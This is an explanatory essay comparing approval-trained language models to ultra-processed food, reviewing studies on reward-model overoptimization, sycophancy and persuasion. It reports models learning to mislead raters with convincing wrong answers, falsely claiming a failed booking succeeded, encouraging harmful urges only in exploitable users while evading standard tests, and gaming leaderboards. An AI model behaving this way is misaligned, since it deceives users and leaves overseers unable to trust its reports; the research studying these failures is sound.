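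Regressional error alone would make the true score rise more slowly than the small model's score, but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because errors depend on quality, since the reward models they tested did not seem to have heavy tails.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people throughout, so their curves show what happens when one model imperfectly predicts another. They say the main limitation of their work is that the curves don't show what happens when people's own choices fail to serve them. The food and retail studies compare products or messages, not amounts of search, so they don't fill this gap.

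*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimization. Skipping the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. The study measured the true quality of the new replies by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred them.

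More recent work asks how far a given amount of feedback can support a search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\rho$ is the chance that any given reply is relevant to a prompt. In their model, replies vary independently in quality, so the data give no reason to expect an uncompared reply to be better than average. If $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are both 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 and a million allow up to 5.4. A thousand times more feedback therefore raises the ceiling by only 38%. With a thousand comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above about 7.6 doesn't raise it at all.

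Food companies may face a similar limit. AI can propose a million recipes, but if people taste only a few dozen, the company has little basis for choosing among the rest. The comparison is loose because real recipes share ingredients, so a company can learn something about other recipes from tasting one.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, searching up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" scores. The highest true score grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted. For their smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57% for $M$. The results therefore rule out gains in proportion to the amount of feedback, but for that model they barely distinguish the predicted curve from a plain logarithm. The researchers leave tests with human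 preferences to future work.

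## What do these cases predict for preference-trained models, and where might the comparison fail?

The food and retail studies observed real people, and Gao and colleagues varied the amount of search. Together, these studies give six predictions about models trained on people's approval. Here, *help* means how much better off a reply leaves the user. Researchers have to measure it separately from approval, for example by checking whether the user's code still works a month later.

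### Six predictions

1. Past some amount of search, approval keeps rising while help stalls or falls. This comes mainly from the mathematics of selection, in which a wide search finds rare options that people badly overrate. "Some amount" could excuse any failure, so researchers should fix a range in advance, such as from a single reply to the best of 10,000. If help is still clearly rising at the end of that range, the prediction is wrong for that range.

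2. Satisfaction ratings do not reveal the loss. In the feeding trials, people ate hundreds more calories on some diets but rated them about as pleasant and filling as the others. The prediction is wrong if users give even slightly lower ratings to the replies that help them less. Those trials were too small to detect slight differences, but an AI company could. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, then 100,000 ratings for each of two models would measure the difference to within about 0.2 points.

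3. The loss gathers in what raters cannot check when they rate. A taster can't perceive what a food will do to their heart, and some customers of the discount retailer decided only after delivery that they didn't want what they had bought. To test this, developers could give half their raters sources, tools and extra time, then train one model on each group's choices. If both models turn out equally bad at the things only the better-equipped raters could check, the prediction is wrong.

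4. Winning outputs combine appealing features that seldom occur together in ordinary text. Oosterlinck and Segers list nine properties behind the appeal of ultra-processed foods, including soft texture, variety, low cost and long shelf life. These foods often combine seven or more of them, while less processed foods combine at most two or three. The prediction is wrong if winning replies combine appealing features no more often than ordinary replies do.

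5. The feature doing the work may be one nobody was watching. Early explanations of overeating focused on taste, but energy density and texture now seem to matter more. Because "may" rules nothing out, researchers should first list the features they suspect, such as length and flattery, and then compare replies matched on all of them. If matching removes nearly all the approval that better help doesn't explain, and does so for several models, the prediction is wrong.

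6. Competition spreads the practice, and the cue then loses its meaning for honest users of it. Suppliers sold the same sales messages to many shops, and false stock notices give shoppers less reason to believe true ones. In a chatbot's reply, the cue might be a confident tone or a cited source. The prediction is wrong if developers don't copy a cue that wins approval for a rival, or if the cue is still as good a guide to accuracy after they have all adopted it.

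The contrast behind the fourth prediction is partly due to selection, because Oosterlinck and Segers chose the nine properties as typical of ultra-processed food. But arithmetic also supports the prediction. Suppose praise, agreement, warmth, confidence and tidy formatting each appear independently in 20% of ordinary replies. All five would then appear together in 1 of every 3,125 replies. If training raised each to 60%, they would appear together in about 8% of replies.

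The sixth prediction has the least evidence, since none of the retail studies measured a cue losing its meaning. The argument for it is mostly theoretical. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* proposes that selecting on a proxy leads to inflation, and an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) illustrates this with peacocks. Peahens preferred larger tails, so tails grew until their disadvantages outweighed the advantage in mating, although no peacock meant to cheat. A confident tone has no such disadvantages for a language model, so its use could spread much further.

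### Who has compared AI to junk food?

Several writers have made the comparison, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Rieck, in *Most AI Interactions are Like Junk Food*, enjoys watching language models rewrite text in the style of Shakespeare but objects to relying on them for much more. McClelland (2026), in *AI is an Ultra-Processed Communication Product*, lists eight similarities between chatbots and ultra-processed food. Most, such as secretive manufacturing, a few dominant companies and environmental damage, have nothing to do with human judgment. The relevant one is that companies may "sweeten" AI companions with flattery to make them habit-forming. McClelland also finds both kinds of product bland beside the work of a good cook or writer, which fits the feeding trials better than it fits the idea of an irresistible product.

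Hagens (2026), in *Ultra-Processed Information*, expects AI content to have its own bliss point, a blend of novelty, polarization and righteousness that keeps people coming back, but offers no measurements to support this forecast. Newport, in *On Ultra-Processed Content*, compares social media's recommendation algorithms, which sift through millions of posts and videos, to food manufacturers, which break corn and soy into basic ingredients and recombine them. Keane, an expert quoted in TIME, makes the closest comparison with shopping, likening chatbot flattery to infinite scrolling and calling the flattery a strategy to produce addictive behaviour. But flattery could spread without a strategy if developers kept whatever users preferred.

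Other writers apply the comparison to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Willoughby, a researcher quoted by Deseret News (2025), calls them "the junk food of relationships" because the initial excitement fades and the chatbot makes no commitment in return. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) reports a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Among those with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use was associated with lower well-being. Zhang, one of the researchers, calls such companionship a "social snack". The survey can't show whether the chatbots made people lonely or whether lonely people used them more.

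Some users make the comparison themselves. Ye (2026), in *Social Snacks*, quotes a user called Ariel, who suspects that ChatGPT "can be manufactured" to make people want more, as junk food can. Another user, Trevor, pays $20 a month for what he jokingly calls a "diet girlfriend", knowing it is a substitute. Ye points out that many users would otherwise be isolated. As with a snack, whether an AI companion is bad for someone depends on what they would have had instead, so a study of companions needs a comparison group of similar people without them.

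*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) develops the argument furthest. Lehman argues that as people get better at engineering supernormal stimuli, such as cheesecake, how attractive something is tells us less about how well it meets a need. In Lehman's simulation, Maslow's gridworld, an agent looks for places that meet five needs, from food and shelter up to self-fulfilment. In the supportive version, the most attractive places also meet needs fastest. The adversarial version adds places that look like better sources of belonging but supply it more slowly. The agent stays until the need is met, so a slow source keeps it longer. If it needs ten units of belonging, a place that supplies two units per step keeps it for five steps, and one that supplies half a unit keeps it for 20. The slow source would score higher on engagement, even though the agent's other needs go unmet while it waits. The simulation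 illustrates the argument but can't test it, because Lehman built in the gap between attraction and need, and the agent's fixed rules prevent it from learning to avoid the slow places.

Elizabeth, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, disputes the food half of the comparison. She thinks "the example of sugar is off" because sugar was a sign of calories, not vitamins, and our ancestors would have benefited from Twinkies. On this view, the signal is accurate, but people have an open-ended preference for something that is good only up to a point. Chatbots could fail through either false signals or excess. A confident wrong answer is a false signal and does harm the first time. Reassurance may be what an anxious person needs at first but bad for them by the fortieth message. A rater who sees one reply at a time could judge all forty correctly and still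 miss the harm.

### Raters can think about what they read

Appetite is partly reflex, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply can stop, reread it and ask whether a compliment was deserved. Fullness depends on gut signals that take time to arrive, and a researcher on the NIH trials suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people eating ultra-processed food quickly may have eaten too much by the time they felt full.

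But appetite isn't only a reflex, if Brunstrom and colleagues are right that people show "nutritional intelligence" when they choose among unprocessed foods. The same people still ate more on the ultra-processed diet, so an ability that works with one set of options may not work with another. People who don't notice flattery also have no particular reason to think harder about it. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted flattering replies more than balanced ones but thought both were equally neutral.

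The objection is strongest against the prediction about satisfaction ratings, which may well fail when raters know the subject and have plenty of time. It barely weakens the prediction about what raters can't check, because even someone who reads career advice carefully can't observe how it will turn out.

### Training can keep a model close to ordinary text

Food companies can sell recipes unlike anything people ate before, whereas many developers penalize a model for moving away from the text it wrote before preference training. The penalty is much better at preventing strange replies than at preventing flattery. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 5% of its replies. Raising that to 60%, with no other change, gives a KL divergence of

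$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.05} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.95} \approx 1.1$$

This is about the same as choosing the best of seven or eight replies. If the starting model wrote a bizarre kind of reply once in a billion times, making it equally common would give a divergence of nearly 12.

The typical faults of early chat models fit this calculation. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists hedging, too many apologies and stock phrases such as "Certainly!", all of which are ordinary English. Most of the predictions therefore hold despite the penalty, though a strong penalty would limit the search and so delay the point at which help stops rising.

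The divergence penalty most weakens the prediction about unusual combinations. Raising the five-feature combination from one reply in 3,125 to 60% of replies gives a divergence of about 4.2, nearly four times that for flattery alone. We should therefore expect such combinations mainly in models trained with a weak penalty or none.

### Developers can change what they reward

A seller earns money from each sale, but a developer can reward something other than approval. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained that it was too flattering. Those complaints also count against the prediction that people won't notice the loss, at least when the flattery is crude. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to keep people chatting, because someone who pays $20 a month brings in no more money by chatting for an extra hour, unless that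 hour makes them more likely to renew.

Food companies can also change course, as Kraft did when it dropped the Maxed Out Lunchables, so the difference is one of degree. Developers still need to keep their users, and one who removes flattery may lose them to a competitor who doesn't. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers who warn that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement", which gives companies a reason to keep it.

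Even a well-meaning platform can misread engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that a platform first work out which of its content is like potato chips and which is like salad, then decide how far to trust engagement for each kind. A small amount of extra data about users can help. Their advice is about social media, but a chatbot developer has the same problem, because changing the reward helps only if the developer knows which replies people overrate.

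If developers do discover the problem and act on it, the first prediction, that help falls as search widens, could fail for their models. The predictions about satisfaction ratings and unchecked qualities would still hold, because they explain why the problem is hard to discover. The prediction about competition depends on whether users leave a developer whose model stops flattering them.

### Users can check an answer and argue with it

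Unlike someone eating a biscuit, a chatbot user can run the code, look up a reference or ask for the case against the advice. Hagens recommends that readers make a habit of such checks and treat a claim as unverified if they can't quickly trace it to a real source.

Checking takes time, though, and people often ask a question because they can't easily answer it themselves. Suppose a reply has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would cost the user $50, an expected loss of $2.50. If checking takes ten minutes and the user values their time at $20 an hour, checking costs $3.33, so a sensible person doesn't check. Asking the same model for counterarguments is quicker, but the new reply comes from the same training and may have the same faults.

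Easy, reliable checks should prevent much of the predicted decline, especially in mathematics and programming. They would also make it harder for a model to win approval with a confident tone alone. If these checks work, the decline should be larger where answers are harder for raters to check, so a model could become better at code while its advice about a divorce became worse.

### Search has also made food safer and products better

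People have benefited greatly from changing their food. Oosterlinck and Segers point out that processing has made food easier to digest and longer-lasting, and the burgers designed by Tac and colleagues show that a search can optimize for more than taste. Preference training has brought similar benefits. Goedecke, a software blogger, notes that rewarding a model for a thumbs-up encourages flattery, but also teaches it to answer the question asked, be accurate and avoid offensive tangents.

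The six predictions are compatible with this objection, which is decisive only against the claim that optimizing for approval always makes products worse. A model trained past the point where it is most helpful may still help people far more than it did before preference training, just as someone may be better off with an imperfect packaged meal than with none. *Dead rats* likewise describes proxy failure as often only partial, and predicts it only where nothing counteracts the pressure to optimize the proxy.

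Some of the improvements in food came from measuring the outcome directly. People can't taste most dangerous bacteria, so manufacturers who wanted safe food had to test for them. This objection doesn't undermine any of the six predictions, but testing the first requires comparing a heavily optimized model with a moderately optimized one, because a comparison with an untrained model could hide the decline.

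### Pleasure may not be why people overeat

The feeding trials give little support to the idea that people eat too much junk food because it is so delicious, though the junk-food comparison usually rests on that idea. IFT reports that Hall, who led the NIH trials, admits that the mechanism is unclear. If taste isn't the main cause, flattery in a chatbot may not correspond to anything important in food.

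One reply is that people can want something more without enjoying it more, as in the snack auction and the cookie-jar experiment. Sacco (2024) explains in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* that bursts of the brain chemical dopamine signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected, rather than pleasure. If someone expects a snack to be worth 5 and it turns out to be worth 8, the error is +3, and the brain learns to value the snack more highly. Once the person expects 8, the error falls to zero, though the snack may be as enjoyable as ever. Sacco thinks some products exploit this system and lead people to overvalue those products. But the article is a commentary with no new data, and dopamine doesn't explain why lowering energy density reduced intake so much in the NIH trial.

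A better reply is that the general argument doesn't depend on pleasure, only on companies selecting for one thing and ignoring another, such as how many calories people need to feel full. The corresponding worry about a chatbot is that training on approval changes something neither the rater nor the developer measures, such as how often users check facts for themselves.

This reading strengthens the predictions about satisfaction ratings and unwatched features, because they come from the same trials that cast doubt on the role of pleasure. It weakens the prediction about combined features, since much of the food evidence for it comes from experiments on reward. The prediction that help eventually stalls or falls gets little support from food on either reading, and rests instead on the mathematics and on experiments with models.

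## Do models trained on approval please people instead of helping them?

Several research groups have trained or selected models for approval and then measured something else, such as whether the answers were correct. Their results are relevant to every prediction except the one about competition.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared approval with correctness directly. The researchers tested two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each task, they sampled 250 questions and asked people whether the model's answers were right. Thirty-five people judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the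 programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers already had reliable answers from untimed readers for the passages and from full sets of tests for the programs.

The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two unnamed models, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about passages. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

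| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were mistaken | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Passages: judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

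Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second case, people ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing at random. If correctness is a measure of help, this fits the prediction that approval keeps rising while help stalls. The results don't show when the stall begins, because Wen and colleagues measured each model only before and after training, whereas Gao and colleagues traced whole curves.

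After training, the passage model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students were not careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

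The results also mostly fit the prediction that the loss is concentrated in what raters can't check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, far too long to read carefully in three minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the people whose judgments trained the second passage reward model had no time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points, so extra time for raters was not enough by itself. Those raters had judged arguments written by people and by GPT-4, which may not have prepared the reward model for the arguments the new model learned to write.

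Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Developers also now rely more on automatic checks for mathematics and code, as Yang, Fu and colleagues describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). But the programming experiment's reward was automatic too, so weak automatic checks are still a risk.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

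Sycophancy is the best-studied way of winning approval without helping. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often apologized when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

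To see whether human preferences encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those labels. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

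Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. As the researchers sampled more replies, up to 32, and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often and deferred less to their wrong suggestions. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so reinforcement learning can't be its only cause.

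In a much larger search, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 replies about each one and again kept the reply the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic. A reward model that always scored truthful replies highest would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, at least one reply was truthful, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Selecting by its scores still produced less sycophancy overall than choosing at random.

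### The 2026 retest

Agreement is justified when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates justified from unjustified agreement. An AI judge assessed whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply supported it. In two checks, the judge matched human labels about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three sets of human preferences: the Anthropic comparisons, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a set collected in five countries to study differences in values.

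The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

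In all three sets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the remaining preference for agreement came when the user was right. These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly in one of the categories where it was least justified. Those voters were judging replies to their own prompts, while the Anthropic crowd workers were only asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The sets also contained different conversations, so we can't be sure that this difference in roles was the reason.

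Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that AI judges can introduce sycophancy if their instructions reward qualities such as empathy or social harmony. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect and trained a small model with instructions that either emphasized or suppressed them. Emphasizing the values raised unjustified agreement by 2.95 points compared with suppressing them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so this is evidence that emphasizing values can increase sycophancy, but not that it usually does.

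Giving a model information about its user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unjustified agreement by 6.97 points. This happened without any further training, so better preference data might not prevent it.

### A small preference for apologies

An imaginary reward model shows how a weak preference in the data could have led early chat models to apologize too much.

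Suppose raters mostly see conversations in which a user has pointed out a real mistake. Replies that apologize usually fix the mistake as well, so they win 60% of comparisons against replies that don't. A reward model that attributes this to the apology will give apologetic replies a bonus of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Now suppose a user objects to a correct answer. An apology gets the same bonus, even though the model made no mistake. If the starting model apologized in 10% of such replies and nothing else affected the scores, the ideal tuned model would apologize in 14% of them with $\beta = 1$ and in 87% with $\beta = 0.1$.

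The raters in this example did nothing wrong. Apologies were associated with better replies in the conversations they saw, just as sweetness is associated with ripeness in fruit. Showing them some conversations in which the user was mistaken would let the reward model learn the difference between an apology and a better reply. Sharma's results don't show whether Claude 1.3 learned to apologize in this way.

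### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that removing flattering replies from the training data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. The researchers used two "teacher" models to write preferred and rejected replies, then trained a "student" model on the pairs with direct preference optimization. The preferred replies agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% versus 6.41%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. The student could still pick up sycophantic agreement, depending on the choice of teachers.

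They suggest that the signal may be spread thinly across many examples. This supports the prediction that models may learn from a feature nobody was watching, since someone checking the data for flattery would have found little to remove. The support is indirect because the preferences came from the choice of teachers, not from human approval. The experiment shows that training can pass on a hidden tendency, but not that raters were rewarding one.

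### Training on thumbs-up from users

Paid raters usually judge replies to someone else's question. Users can also give replies to their own questions a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs the developer nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what might happen if developers trained models on these ratings. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

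In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and rewarded replies that encouraged those urges. The model began to encourage the urges, although its original safety training had taught it not to.

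Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged only them while giving everyone else suitable advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two with such users on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none.

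Standard tests also often missed the problem. Even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored no worse than before on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

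Because the users were simulated, this result shows what training can do but doesn't estimate how often it happens. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. In one setting, users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the model more highly for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI had to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they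 seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Its standard tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and general usefulness, looked good.
- In a split test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it.
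- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

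The split test supports the prediction that satisfaction ratings won't reveal a loss, since the ratings favoured a model that OpenAI itself judged to be worse. But the wider public noticed within a few days. This may be partly because a compliment that is pleasant once can be irritating by the tenth time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The number of users probably mattered too. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a small share of annoyed users could produce many complaints. OpenAI published no figures from the split test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version, or whether some disliked it from the start.

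The episode fits the prediction about unwatched features less well. OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no test for it that could delay a release. It has since said it will add such tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to hold back a launch.

### What flattering advice does to people

OpenAI's accounts describe the model's behaviour but not how it affected people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both approval and a separate outcome in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read advice that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot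 over eight turns.

| Effect of sycophantic advice, compared with critical advice | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic advice more and were more willing to return for advice on similar questions. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People thought less of the advice when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

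In these experiments, people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make amends. The prediction was only that ratings would not reflect the loss, as in the feeding trials, where people rated the diets about equally. A company that kept whichever advice scored best would have chosen the sycophantic version every time.

Whether that version was worse for people depends on the case. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants in them may have been right not to apologize. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from critical advice making people doubt themselves. The experiments recorded people's intentions soon after the advice, not whether their relationships improved.

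The same team tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. These models, which included GPT-4o, are no longer the newest, but this level of flattery was normal in products people were using.

### Leaderboards that run on votes

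Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

This is best-of-n with whole models as the options. Suppose 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. In practice the versions would also differ in how much they appealed to voters, so the winner would probably be both luckier and more appealing to them.

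Chatbot Arena didn't require the version of a model on its leaderboard to match the one available to the public. Meta entered an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version it released, so a high rank for the experimental version was weak evidence about the released one.

Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as the model adapting to the leaderboard rather than improving in general. The gain alone doesn't show this, because training on what people really ask may also make a model more useful to them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how often its models appeared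 there.

### Length, formatting and emojis

Voters may also reward a reply's appearance. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to formats popular on Chatbot Arena. Length is a well-known example of the same problem in training. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and others in which a model trained with a reward model based on users' upvotes wrote longer but worse replies. According to Huang, Xia and colleagues in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), models also exploit headings and other formatting, certain stock phrases, and emojis.

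Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by updating the reward model as the language model changed. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares models' replies, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points after adjusting for length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from longer replies, even though the method was meant to prevent such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues call traits like length "survivor features", because they still affect the score after training has reduced many qualities to a single number.

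The prediction was that winning replies combine appealing features that seldom occur together. These studies mostly examine one feature at a time, so they don't test it. Cheng's first experiment came closer because it varied warmth and flattery independently. Warmth didn't significantly change how much flattery affected people's judgment of the conflict, and flattery increased their trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm. At least in that case, the two features together had no more effect than we would expect from each alone. A proper test would count how often length, praise, confidence and formatting occur together as the search widens.

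### Have models become less sycophantic?

The 2023 and 2026 studies don't show a trend, because they used different questions and counted different things as sycophancy. Sharma's team mostly tested facts, while Cheng's tested advice about personal conflicts, and a model could easily improve on one and get worse on the other. Williams's results are another reason for caution, since a stable score can hide harmful behaviour toward a few users.

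A model's sycophancy score can fall sharply while the model makes more mistakes. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 conversations, and a model agrees with 90% of them whether they are right or not. It wrongly agrees with 18 people and wrongly contradicts eight, for 26 mistakes. If developers train it to agree half as often, its sycophancy halves to nine wrong agreements, but it wrongly contradicts 44 people, for 53 mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by also recording when a model disputes a valid claim.

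## What happens when models are optimized to persuade, sell or keep people talking?

Snack makers care more about what people buy than about what they say they like. A company may likewise want a language model to change a vote, make a sale or prolong a conversation. Some researchers have optimized models for these kinds of targets, and their results bear directly on the six predictions, which are about what optimization produces. Others have instructed models to persuade, or examined finished products. Those studies show what models can do and what companies have built, but not which behaviours optimization would favour without anyone asking for them.

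### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

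All the models had instructions to persuade. The researchers also tried two ways of optimizing two open Llama models for persuasion. First, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Second, they used best-of-n, choosing among at least 12 replies at each turn with a reward model. They had trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind.

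Picking the most persuasive reply raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller Llama model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate examples had no significant effect on persuasion, but accuracy rose by 4.89 points, perhaps because stronger models had written many of the examples.

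Using a reward model to choose replies added only about 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from. If so, making the replies more varied would help more than generating a larger number of them.

OpenAI's own training produced a larger change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so this comparison doesn't show that the company was optimizing for persuasion or approval.

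If we use accuracy as a measure of help, the Llama results fit the prediction that help falls as search widens. But the researchers compared only two amounts of search, so the results can't show where a decline begins. The researchers also measured people's opinions about policies, not whether people came to believe the false claims.

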